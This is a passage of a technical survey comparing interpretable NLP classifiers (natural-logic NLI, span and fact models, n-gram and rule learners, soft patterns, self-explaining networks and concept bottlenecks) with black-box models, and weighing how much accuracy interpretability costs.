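Natural logic is a way of reasoning with the phrases of a sentence without translating them into formulas. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combines it with GPT-2, an early language model, in a classifier that works in five steps.

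1. A parser splits the hypothesis into phrases.
2. GPT-2 processes the premise and then the hypothesis from left to right. At each phrase of the hypothesis, a small added network chooses how the matching part of the premise relates to it. The premise's phrase can have the same meaning, be narrower ("cat" to "animal"), be broader ("animal" to "cat"), exclude it ("cat" to "dog") or be unrelated.
3. A fixed rule adjusts the relation to its context. Under "not", for example, narrower and broader trade places.
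4. A fixed table combines the adjusted relation with the result so far, which starts as "same".
5. The final result determines the label. "Same" and "narrower" mean entailment, "excludes" means contradiction, and "broader" and "unrelated" mean neutral.

Take the premise "The child does not love sports" and the hypothesis "The kid doesn't like table tennis".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Relation | Adjusted for context | Result so far |
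|---|---|---|---|---|
| the child | the kid | same | same | same |
| does not love | doesn't like | same | same | same |
| sports | table tennis | broader | narrower | narrower |

"Sports" is broader than "table tennis", but disliking all sports is a narrower claim than disliking one of them, so the result is "narrower" and the label is entailment. The table in step 4 matters more when several relations differ from "same". If the result so far is "narrower" and the next relation is "excludes", the new result is "excludes". For example, if all poodles are dogs and no dogs are cats, then no poodles are cats.

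SNLI has no labels for the individual relations, so Feng and colleagues trained the model with REINFORCE, rewarding chains of relations that led to the correct label. Because a wrong chain can also produce the correct label by luck, they revised many of the sampled chains during training, using a dictionary database that records, for example, that "animal" is more general than "cat".

GPT-2 reads left to right, but BERT processes the whole hypothesis at once, so replacing GPT-2 with BERT made information about the last phrase available at the first. The BERT version usually decided the label at the first phrase and then chose later relations that left it unchanged. Human judges accepted 29 of 100 explanations from the BERT version and 80 of 100 from the GPT-2 version. Both versions apply the same rules, so the rules alone don't prevent leakage.

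The next table compares the model with black-box models on SNLI and on four test sets of logical inference. All the models were trained on SNLI. In HELP, MED and MoNLI, the two sentences differ by one change, often under a negation or another context that reverses the relation. The fourth test set requires the model to combine two relations.

| Model | SNLI | HELP | MED | MoNLI | Two-step logic |
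|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.1% | 51.4% | 45.9% | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-2 | 89.5% | 52.1% | 44.8% | 57.5% | 48.3% |
| Natural logic with GPT-2 | 87.5% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 87.8% | 62.2% |

The comparison with GPT-2 is nearly matched. On SNLI, the natural-logic model is 2.0 points less accurate than GPT-2, which means 19% more errors. Feng and colleagues attribute many of the additional errors to the parser that identifies negated contexts and to pairs that are ambiguous between contradiction and neutral. On HELP, MED and MoNLI, which have only two labels, the black-box models score only slightly above chance or below it, and the natural-logic model is 14 to 30 points more accurate than GPT-2.

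These tests favour the natural-logic model because they cover the rules its designers built in. It also had extra training data, made by swapping the premise and hypothesis in entailment pairs. Without this data, its lead over GPT-2 on MED shrinks from 22 points to 10.

SNLI accuracy is a poor guide to whether the chain of relations is right. Removing the revision step from training left the model's SNLI accuracy practically unchanged at 87.6%, but lowered its MoNLI accuracy from 87.8% to 74.4%.

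The model is also brittle. In another experiment, it was trained on 3,270 simple sentence pairs and reached 95.1% accuracy on new combinations of the same words, compared with 69.2% for BERT. Adding a phrase such as "Near the shore" to the start of both sentences doesn't change the relation between them, but it lowered the model's accuracy to 61.5% and BERT's to 49.3%.

### Fixed rules over spans and facts

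*Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) uses simpler rules. The model cuts the hypothesis into spans, and BERT judges each span against the whole premise. If any span contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction. If none does but at least one is neutral, the label is neutral. Otherwise, the label is entailment. In one pair, the premise describes a man in a wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. The model judges only "carrying a surfboard" to be neutral, so it labels the whole pair neutral.

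On SNLI, the span model reached 90.3% accuracy and ordinary BERT 90.8%, averaged over five seeds. With this 0.44-point gap, the span model made 5% more errors. The gap narrowed to 0.28 points when the model also trained on the words people highlighted in *e-SNLI*, and to 0.17 points with DeBERTa-base as the encoder. An earlier model that Stacey and colleagues cite applied much the same rules but reached only 84.5%, so most of its loss came from how it was trained rather than from the rules.

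The span model loses less accuracy than the natural-logic model, but it also explains less. It shows that "carrying a surfboard" decided the label, but not how BERT judged that span, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment is no more interpretable than an ordinary network's. The model also considers combinations of neighbouring spans, and it tended to rely on these until the researchers hid them in a tenth of the training examples.

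For longer premises, *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) splits the premise instead. GPT-3 lists the facts in the premise, and DeBERTa compares each fact with the hypothesis. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the label is contradiction. If none does but at least one entails it, the label is entailment. Otherwise, the label is neutral.

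This rule fails when the evidence is spread over two facts. In one example, the premise is that an album came out in November 1992 and peaked at number 23, and the hypothesis is that it hit number 23 in 1992. Neither fact is enough alone. At test time, GPT-3 therefore also uses the hypothesis to generate one more fact that combines the relevant information.

Stacey and colleagues tested the fact model on ANLI, a dataset whose pairs were collected to be hard for existing models. With DeBERTa-base, the fact model scored 60.7%, compared with 58.5% for DeBERTa-base alone. With DeBERTa-large, it scored 67.7%, slightly below the 68.1% for DeBERTa-large alone.

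The fact model also relied on GPT-3, so its gain with the smaller encoder is not evidence that interpretability improves accuracy. Replacing the fact written for the hypothesis with a second general list of facts lowered validation accuracy from 60.4% to 58.6%, which removed most of the lead. The fact written for the hypothesis is also the least transparent part of the explanation, since an opaque model has already selected what is relevant.

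### Shortcuts in the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that labels 67% of SNLI examples correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Stronger networks do a little better, with BERT reaching 70.8% in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021).

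The clues come from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write an entailed sentence, they often made the premise more general, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". The example in their instructions may have encouraged this, because its entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors". For a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or described someone sleeping, and for a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose or an adjective.

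Hypotheses written by language models also seem to contain clues to the label. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

To see how much other models depend on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. An LSTM scored 92.6% on the easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that InferSent scored over 95% on easy pairs and under 60% on hard ones.

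Explanations are much harder to guess from the hypothesis than labels are. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write explanations and another to choose labels, both from the hypothesis alone. For the first 100 test pairs, about 7 explanations and 66 labels were correct.

### Does a model without shortcuts generalize better?

If interpretable inference models score lower on SNLI only because they can't use these shortcuts, they should do better wherever the shortcuts don't work.

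Asael and colleagues tested this idea with a model that provably can't use the hypothesis alone. For each of the three labels, it estimates how probable the premise is given the hypothesis and that label:

P(label | premise, hypothesis) = P(premise | label, hypothesis) / (sum of the same term over all three labels)

The model applies Bayes' rule, giving each label a probability of one third before it processes the premise. Averaged over all possible premises, each label's probability is still one third, so the hypothesis alone can't make any label more likely than the others. In a second version, further training on the labels reintroduced some of the shortcuts. All the models in the table use the pretrained transformer BART.

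| Model | SNLI test set | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.4% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8% | 81.0% |
| No shortcuts | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Few shortcuts | 86.3% | 82.2% |

The model without shortcuts lost 20 points on the full test set, but it was also 8 points worse than the ordinary classifier on the hard pairs. Asael and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting every word of the premise, when only about a fifth of the words matter for the label. Much of the 20-point loss therefore does not come from giving up shortcuts.

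The version with few shortcuts fits the argument better, since it lost 4.5 points on the full test set but gained 1.2 on the hard pairs. On MultiNLI, however, the same kind of model lost 6.0 points overall and 2.4 on the hard pairs.

Other experiments show that a model can rely less on shortcuts without losing test accuracy. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained BERT to be less confident when a shortcut gives the right answer. They first trained an ordinary model, which assigns probability p to each label, and a model that uses only the shortcut, which assigns probability β to the correct label. They then trained BERT to reproduce probabilities proportional to p^(1−β). If the shortcut-only model is certain of the correct label, β is 1 and all the labels become equally likely. If β is 0, the ordinary model's probabilities don't change.

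This left accuracy on MultiNLI at 84.3% and raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%. In HANS, each hypothesis reuses words from its premise, as in "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", so a model that equates shared words with entailment fails. When the shortcut was relying on the hypothesis alone, accuracy on hard MultiNLI pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.3%, again with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that removing a different safeguard against shortcuts lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.2 points. All these models are black boxes, so better generalization doesn't require interpretability either.

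The interpretable models have mixed results on new data. The span model in the table was trained on 1,000 SNLI pairs and human highlights, and the fact model was trained on ANLI.

| Interpretable model | Test data | Black box | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans (BERT) | SNLI | 73.9% | 74.1% |
| | SNLI, hard pairs | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| | MultiNLI, same genres as its training set | 48.5% | 54.8% |
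| | MultiNLI, other genres | 49.2% | 57.1% |
| | HANS | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Facts (DeBERTa-base) | ANLI | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| | ConTRoL, long passages | 53.7% | 49.1% |
| | RTE | 85.0% | 80.8% |
| | WNLI | 59.6% | 70.7% |

The span model's gains of 6 to 8 points on MultiNLI are significant, though the researchers used very little training data. The gains probably don't come from avoiding hypothesis shortcuts, because the model does no better than BERT on the hard SNLI pairs. Its design doesn't rule out such shortcuts either. BERT can still treat a span containing "nobody" as a contradiction regardless of the premise, which Stacey and colleagues list among the model's limitations. The fact model is less accurate than its black box on two of the three new datasets. The loss of shortcuts is therefore not a good excuse for these models' lower accuracy on SNLI.

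### Asking a language model to explain first

A prompted language model can be made to explain before it labels just by changing the instruction. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT on 100 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The explanation was a score between −1 and 1 for every word. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only the label, 85% when it gave the scores first, and 88% when it gave them after the label.

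With only 100 sentences, the seven-point drop could be due to chance. By McNemar's test, it would be significant only if the explain-first prompt got at most one sentence right that the label-only prompt got wrong. The word scores can't have caused the drop to 88%, because ChatGPT wrote them after giving the label. The longer instructions may have been a distraction. Huang and colleagues suggest that word scores are a poor way to reason about sentiment, so the result may not apply to explanations in ordinary sentences. ChatGPT has also improved much since 2023.

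In a more recent study, *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of explanation separately. Four models classified images from a few labelled examples. Their average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% when they had to justify the label in description logic, a formal language for defining categories, so they made about 60% more errors.

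Most of this fall comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three lost less than a point on average. A short explanation in ordinary language lowered the four-model average by only about 0.2 points, a difference well within chance. The loss seems to come from the unfamiliar format rather than from explaining, and something similar may be true of ChatGPT's word scores.

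Even where a written explanation does not reduce accuracy, it may not be faithful. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite studies in which language models answered without using their written reasoning or gave plausible but misleading reasons. This can happen because the model still has access to the original input and can base the label on that instead. Explain-then-predict prevents this by hiding the sentence pair from the network that chooses the label. The label then depends on the text that the reader sees, but how the other network produced that text remains unexplained.

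## Linear, additive and pattern-matching text classifiers

Unlike explain-then-predict models, some older and simpler classifiers have no opaque part. A reader could work out the label by hand from a list of weights or rules. These classifiers are the strictest test of how much interpretability reduces accuracy, because every step from the words to the label must be interpretable.

### Why single words are not enough

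A bag-of-words linear model gives every word in its vocabulary one weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a text, adds a constant, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero.

Such a model can't handle negation. Suppose it has to label "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. If g, d and n are the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", it must satisfy four conditions:

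- good: b + g > 0
- not bad: b + n + d > 0
- bad: b + d < 0
- not good: b + n + g < 0

Adding the first two lines gives 2b + g + n + d > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b + g + n + d < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights labels all four phrases correctly. The proof relies only on each word contributing the same amount wherever it occurs, so neither more training data nor weights from a better source would help.

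Adding word pairs as features solves the problem. With b = 0, the weights can be 1 for "good", −1 for "bad", 0 for "not", −2 for the pair "not good" and 2 for the pair "not bad". The total is then 1 for "good" and "not bad" and −1 for "bad" and "not good", matching the labels.

But word pairs can't capture longer phrases. Linking "not" to "good" in "not a very good film" takes a four-word sequence, and the number of possible sequences (n-grams) grows exponentially with their length. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, note that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word sequences. In one of their datasets, 2,313 sentences of financial news, 91% of the three-word sequences occur only once. A classifier can't learn a reliable weight from one occurrence, and it learns no weight for a sequence missing from the training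 data.

### N-gram models with and without help from BERT

Singh and colleagues use a pretrained network to fill in these weights. Their model, Aug-GAM (later renamed Aug-Linear), works in three steps.

1. BERT, fine-tuned on the dataset, turns each n-gram into a vector φ without access to the rest of the text.
2. The model adds up the vectors of all n-grams in the text.
3. It multiplies the sum by a learned vector w and adds a constant.

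Multiplying the sum by w is the same as multiplying each φ by w and adding the products, so each n-gram contributes a fixed number. One can compute these numbers in advance, store them in a dictionary and discard BERT. The result is an ordinary linear model, but its rare n-grams have sensible weights because BERT gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings.

The table compares Aug-GAM with the better of two ordinary n-gram models for each dataset, Aug-GAM restricted to single words, and fine-tuned BERT.

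| Dataset | N-grams | BERT vectors, single words | Aug-GAM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news, sentiment | 85.0% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, sentiment | 75.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| SST-2, sentiment | 83.4% | 81.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Tweets, six emotions | 89.2% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

Ordinary n-gram models score 4 to 13 points below BERT, and on SST-2 they make more than twice as many errors. Aug-GAM narrows the gap to 4–6 points. Both Aug-GAM and the BERT baseline rely on a fine-tuned BERT, so the comparison is nearly matched, and the gap measures the accuracy lost by forbidding interactions between n-grams, such as when a "but" halfway through a sentence cancels everything before it.

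The single-word column shows how much negation and similar problems reduce accuracy in practice. This version scores 2 to 6 points below Aug-GAM, and the negation proof applies to it however good BERT's vectors are.

Many texts can be classified accurately without modeling interactions. Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest. Accuracy was on average only 0.5 points lower than with BERT alone, and the decisions for half of the texts would be fully readable.

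The gap also tends to be smaller on long texts and in topic classification. Hong and colleagues' bag-of-words model trailed DistilBERT by only 5.4 points on full IMDB reviews, probably because a long review contains so many opinion words that one misread negation rarely determines the label. Wei and Zhu's bag-of-words model made almost no errors when classifying DBPedia texts by topic.

### More data for a linear model

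Suvanto (2025), in *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, used more reviews instead of a network to fill in the missing weights. A linear model on sequences of up to three words reached 89.5% accuracy on IMDB. Suvanto then trained a second linear model on 20 million Rotten Tomatoes reviews and merged the two, averaging the weights for n-grams that appeared in both models and keeping the Rotten Tomatoes weight for n-grams that appeared only in that model. Accuracy rose to 92.5%.

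This is half a point below the 93.0% that *Contrast-CAT* (2025) lists for BERT-base on IMDB, but 2.3 points below the fine-tuned RoBERTa in Valdes Gonzalez's test, which means about 45% more errors. The linear model also makes more than twice as many errors as Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these comparisons is matched, because the linear model learned from millions of additional labelled film reviews, and a fine-tuned encoder could learn from those too.

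Suvanto also reports results for telling transcribed speech from written text, with 9.7 million training sentences. The linear model reached 95.3% accuracy and the best neural model 97.3%. Even with that much data, the linear model made about 74% more errors.

Because the model is a sum, a reader can trace a mistake to individual weights. One favourable IMDB review complains that the camera work "stinks" and looks like an early music video. In the original model, that sentence contributed −9.46, which helped turn the label negative. After the merger, it contributed −6.92, and the model labelled the review correctly.

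Reading the weights takes some effort, though. That sentence has 16 words and punctuation marks, so up to 45 overlapping n-grams contribute to its score. Individual weights can also be hard to interpret. In the original model, "great" had a weight of 1.49 and "terrible" had a weight of −2.24, although the words are about equally strong. Suvanto attributes such imbalances to differences in how often people use each word.

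### Transferring a black box's knowledge

Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2021), in *DISK-CSV*, train a small readable classifier alongside a black box. For each class, they learn one vector v. Extra terms in the training loss pull this vector towards the average word vector of the texts that the black box assigns to the class, and towards the black box's last internal state. Another term pushes the class vectors apart. To classify a text, the small model averages its word vectors into x̄ and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to x̄:

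x̄·v / (‖x̄‖ ‖v‖)

The length ‖x̄‖ is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class wins. Without it, a class's score is the average of the fixed numbers that the words in the text have for that class. With two classes, the small model is therefore a bag-of-words linear model with b = 0, and the negation proof applies to it. Babiker and colleagues let users ask for the importance of a phrase such as "not too bad", but which of two classes the phrase favours depends only on the average of its three words' leanings.

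Yet the small model beat the black box it learned from in every comparison, across six kinds of network and four datasets. On IMDB, the small models scored 79.1% to 81.9% and the black boxes 74.5% to 79.7%. On AG News, which has four topics, the small models scored 89.6% to 90.5% and the black boxes 87.1% to 88.9%.

These black boxes were very weak. Babiker and colleagues trained them from random word vectors without tuning their settings, and limited each IMDB review to 50 words and each news item to 20. In *Contrast-CAT*, BERT-base scores 13 points higher on IMDB than the best of them, and even Hong and colleagues' bag of words, which used full reviews, scores 8 points higher. As with ProtoLens and MPNet, the result doesn't show how the small model would compare with a well-trained network. It also doesn't show that the transfer helped, which would take a comparison with the same class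 vectors trained on their own.

### Rules written by a language model

Language models can now write readable classifiers. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, which builds a set of weighted rules in rounds.

1. It draws up to 100 labelled training examples, favouring those that the rules so far get wrong.
2. A language model writes one rule for the positive class as a short program, such as a search for a text pattern.
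3. CLIPPER runs the rule on all the training data and adds up the weights of the positive examples it matches (p) and the negative ones (q). The rule's own weight is α = ½ log(p/q), apart from a small correction that avoids division by zero.
4. If it accepts the rule, it multiplies the weight of each matching positive example by e^(−α) and of each matching negative example by e^α.

Suppose a rule matches positive examples with a total weight of 0.20 and negative examples with a total weight of 0.02. The rule's weight is ½ log 10, or 1.15. After step 4, each group has a total weight of 0.063. The same rule would now get a weight of zero, so a different rule has to be chosen in the next round.

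CLIPPER classifies a text by summing a constant and the weights of the rules that match it, and no longer uses the language model at this stage. *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners* describes a different method, in which a language model extracts concepts from each input and readable rules combine them, so every prediction still includes an opaque step.

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, which searches for rules using only statistics, and HS-Tree, which learns a decision tree. The table shows accuracy after training on 750 examples. The Amazon, IMDb and Yelp texts are single sentences, not full reviews.

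| Dataset | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 98.0% | 96.3% | 93.9% |
| Spam in YouTube comments | 91.7% | 66.0% | 93.4% |
| Amazon, sentiment | 80.8% | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| IMDb, sentiment | 75.2% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| Yelp, sentiment | 80.4% | 71.2% | 72.6% |

CLIPPER's average is 85.2%, about 11 points above SLIPPER's. Richer rules explain only part of this lead, since CLIPPER still averaged 83.6% when Kumar and colleagues limited it to checking whether words occur, as SLIPPER does. They credit the language model's background knowledge, which lets it classify "dreadful" as negative even if the word is rare in the sample. The model's training data might also have included these public datasets. On abstracts of economics papers whose labels were published after the model's training ended, CLIPPER led SLIPPER by 1.5 points (93.1% against 91.6%).

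These text experiments include no neural classifier, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using rules. The same language model labelling the sentences directly would be an obvious baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94.5% on SST-2 suggests that the gap on the three sentiment datasets is well over ten points. Rules do much better on spam, where particular words and links identify a message as spam. They do badly when there are many classes and the evidence is subtle. For example, neither CLIPPER nor SLIPPER exceeded 31% accuracy at choosing the right one of 55 medical calculators from a patient's notes.

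### Soft patterns

Rules and n-grams match exactly or not at all. Schwartz, Thomson and Smith (2018), in *SoPa*, introduced patterns that match by degrees. Each pattern is a small weighted automaton, a chain of states with a score for every move. From each state, it can make one of three moves:

- take the next word and advance to the next state
- take the next word and stay in the same state, which lets extra words into the pattern
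- advance without taking a word, which lets the pattern skip one

Each move that takes a word has a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the word's vector, so similar words score similarly. A match's score is the product of its moves' scores, and a pattern's score for a text is that of its best match anywhere in the text. If a pattern for negated praise scores 0.9 for "not" and 0.8 for "good", it scores 0.72 on "not good". If staying in place for "very" scores 0.6, the pattern scores 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43, on "not very good". An n-gram model would need a separate weight for the longer phrase.

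SoPa learns 30 to 70 such patterns. The table compares it with two black-box models and a logistic regression on exact patterns, which can contain wildcards.

| Task | Exact patterns | CNN | Bi-LSTM | SoPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two labels | 75.5% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Amazon electronics reviews | 88.5% | 90.2% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Right or wrong story endings | 62.2% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 66.5% |

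SoPa matches the Bi-LSTM with about a sixth to a third of its parameters. Its lead on the Treebank is 15 of 1,821 sentences, which could be chance. Schwartz and colleagues also trained all the models on smaller samples, from 100 examples up to 2,500 on the Treebank and 10,000 on Amazon. With 100 examples, SoPa was far ahead of the other models, especially the Bi-LSTM, probably because the restriction limited overfitting. The comparison predates pretrained encoders, which now also help when training data is scarce.

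The CNN baseline is somewhat suspect. Without the two flexible moves, and with scores added instead of multiplied, SoPa is mathematically a one-layer CNN with filters of several widths. This version scored 85.0% on the Treebank, 2.8 points above the CNN in the table. That gap between two versions of nearly the same network is larger than the gap between SoPa and the Bi-LSTM.

SoPa is also less readable than the exact patterns. A reader can list the phrases that match a pattern best, such as "mesmerizing portrait of a", but a small neural network turns the pattern scores into a label. Schwartz and colleagues explain a label post hoc, by setting each pattern's score to zero in turn and observing how the output changes. They point out that their methods work equally well for CNNs. The exact patterns feed a plain weighted sum and score 2 to 10 points lower than SoPa. Part of that difference comes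 from SoPa's pretrained word vectors, which the exact patterns don't use.

### Coefficients that depend on the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to keep the form of a linear model and gain the power of a network. As in Ji and colleagues' notation, their model is a sum whose coefficients vary with the input:

f(x) = Σ θ_i(x)·h_i(x)

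The h_i are features that a person can understand, such as the presence of a word, and a neural network computes the coefficients θ_i. The explanation lists each feature with its coefficient. This solves the negation problem without word pairs, because the coefficient of "good" can be 1 in most texts and −1 in texts that contain "not".

The form alone rules out almost nothing. For any black box F and any feature h₁ that isn't zero for the inputs in question, we can set θ₁(x) = F(x)/h₁(x) and all the other coefficients to zero. Then f(x) = F(x) for every such input. If h₁ is the presence of the word "the", the model is as accurate as the black box on every text containing "the", and its explanation for each label is that word. The sum is correct, but it gives no insight into the decision. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves say that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable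 than any deep network.

The constraint is stability, meaning that similar inputs should have similar coefficients. If the features are the inputs themselves, the slope of f with respect to x_j is θ_j(x) plus a term that comes from changes in the coefficients. Training penalizes the size of this term. With a strong penalty, the model behaves like an ordinary linear model near each input.

On images of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty, 99.03% with a mild one and 98.7% with the strongest. The strongest penalty therefore lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which is about 46% more errors. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left language to future work, and the penalty could reduce accuracy more there. "Good" and "not good" differ by one word, but the coefficient of "good" has to change sign between them. A penalty strong enough to prevent that would turn a model with single-word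 features back into a bag of words.

### Explanation layers beside the classifier

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) applied self-explaining networks to text by adding two layers to the pretrained transformers XLNet and RoBERTa.

- The local layer scores every phrase in the input. It subtracts the vector of the whole sentence from that of the phrase and computes label probabilities from the difference, as an estimate of the prediction without the phrase. The phrase's relevance is how far this estimate falls below the actual probability of the predicted label.
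- The global layer retrieves the phrases from the training data whose vectors are most similar to that of the input.

Each explanation layer also predicts the label during training, and its errors count towards the loss. Although Rajagopal and colleagues call the model self-explaining, an ordinary output layer on top of the transformer computes the final label without using the explanations, so deleting both explanation layers after training would not change any prediction.

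The table shows accuracy without and with the added layers, when the global layer retrieves five phrases.

| Task | Examples | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 872 | 93.4% → 94.6% | 94.8% → 95.1% |
| SST-5, sentiment with five labels | 1,101 | 53.8% → 55.2% | 53.5% → 54.3% |
| TREC-6, question types | 500 | 96.6% → 96.4% | 97.0% → 97.6% |
| TREC-50, finer question types | 499 | 82.8% → 83.0% | 89.0% → 89.4% |
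| SUBJ, subjective or objective | 1,000 | 96.2% → 96.4% | 96.2% → 96.3% |

The SST-2 scores are for the development set, so RoBERTa's gain is two or three sentences and XLNet's about ten. By McNemar's test, even XLNet's gain would be significant only if the two versions disagreed on no more than about two dozen sentences. Accuracy rose in nine of the ten comparisons, so there may be a small real benefit, perhaps because the extra losses reduce overfitting. But Rajagopal and colleagues tried four values for the weight of each extra loss and reported the best configuration, while the plain transformers had no such weights to tune.

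The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to produce these explanations without losing accuracy. The transformer doesn't depend on the explanations to make its predictions, so the experiment can't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by doing so.

Another of their tests addresses that question more directly. Following the FRESH procedure of Jain and colleagues, they trained a separate BERT classifier on the explanations alone. On sentiment, it reached 84% with the top phrases from the local layer and 90% with the full text, a loss of six points. It did better with the phrases from the global layer than with the full text, which Rajagopal and colleagues take as a sign that these phrases help clarify the input. Leakage is a simpler explanation. The retrieved phrases come from other texts, and a transformer that has already classified a review as positive will tend to retrieve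 praise, so the second classifier only has to recover the first one's prediction.

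## Concept layers in text classifiers and language models

Anyone can check the sum in a linear text classifier, but it may include thousands of words and phrases. A concept bottleneck model instead sums scores for a short list of properties that people have named. An encoder scores the text on each property, and a simple output layer computes the label from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 for images, and researchers soon adapted it to text.

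### A restaurant review in three scores

Suppose a classifier uses three concepts, food, service and price, to decide whether a restaurant review is positive. Each concept scores 1 if the reviewer praises it, −1 if they criticize it and 0 if they don't mention it. The review "Superb pasta at a fair price, but the waiter ignored us" scores 1 for food, −1 for service and 1 for price.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
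|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Service | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Price | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, and the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), turns this into an 82% probability that the review is positive. A reader can see that the good food outweighed the bad service.

Such a model can lose accuracy because a concept is missing. If the reviewer adds that loud music made them leave before dessert, and gives a negative rating, the three scores and the prediction stay the same. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the output layer has no input for noise.

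It can also lose accuracy because the encoder scores a concept wrongly. If the encoder treats "pasta to die for" as a complaint and scores food at −1, the total falls to −2.5 and the probability to 8%. In this case the user can change the food score to 1 by hand, which is called an intervention, and the probability returns to 82%.

### Two ways to hide the loss

Developers often train the encoder and the output layer together on the labels. Training then favors any score that leads to the right label, even if the score no longer matches its name. For the review with the loud music, the encoder could lower the food score from 1 to 0.1. The total becomes 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.3, and the model correctly predicts a negative rating, but anyone who reads the explanation will wrongly conclude that the food was mediocre. This problem, called concept leakage, resembles the leakage in selection models,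 except that the label information is in the scores rather than in the choice of words.

Interventions can expose leakage. In the example, setting the food score to its true value makes the prediction wrong again. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes a similar failure on one image dataset, where standard concept bottlenecks were highly accurate but correcting their concepts by hand did not help. One defense is to allow only yes-or-no scores, which can carry less extra information. Another is to train the encoder on concept labels alone, so the class labels can't influence the scores. Either can lower the measured accuracy, because leaked information helps the prediction.

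The other way to hide an accuracy loss is to add a term that isn't tied to any named concept. Suppose the restaurant model gets a fourth term, r(x), which the encoder computes without constraints to capture whatever the named concepts miss. Like the input-dependent coefficients of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, this term lets the model match any black box, however bad the named concepts are, so the explanation is informative only if something keeps r small.

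### Concepts scored by a language model

In Text Bottleneck Models (TBMs), by Josh Ludan and colleagues, GPT-4 both proposes the concepts and scores each text on them. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), the search for concepts runs in rounds, and after each round of training the language model extracts further concepts from the examples with the highest loss. This directly targets missing concepts. For example, a batch of misclassified reviews about noisy restaurants would probably lead to a concept for noise.

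The procedure requires many model calls because every text needs a score for every concept. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that scoring the 560,000 training texts of DBPedia on 476 concepts would take about 267 million calls. The published tests of TBMs used about 250 examples per dataset. Even if all of those were test examples, the standard error at 90% accuracy would be 1.9 points, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. A matched baseline for a TBM would be GPT-4 labelling the text directly. Comparing a TBM with a smaller fine-tuned network would mix the effect of the bottleneck with the advantage of using GPT-4 as a much stronger encoder.

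The model in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), which later papers call C3M, is cheaper to run. A pretrained encoder such as BERT turns the text into a vector, a second network turns the vector into concept values, and an output layer computes the label. A concept such as "Food" can be positive, negative or unknown. People annotated some of the concepts, and ChatGPT generated and labelled others. The trained model runs without ChatGPT.

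In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a matched comparison for two models of this type, using RoBERTa throughout.

| Reviews with concept labels | RoBERTa | Concept bottleneck | Sparse concept bottleneck |
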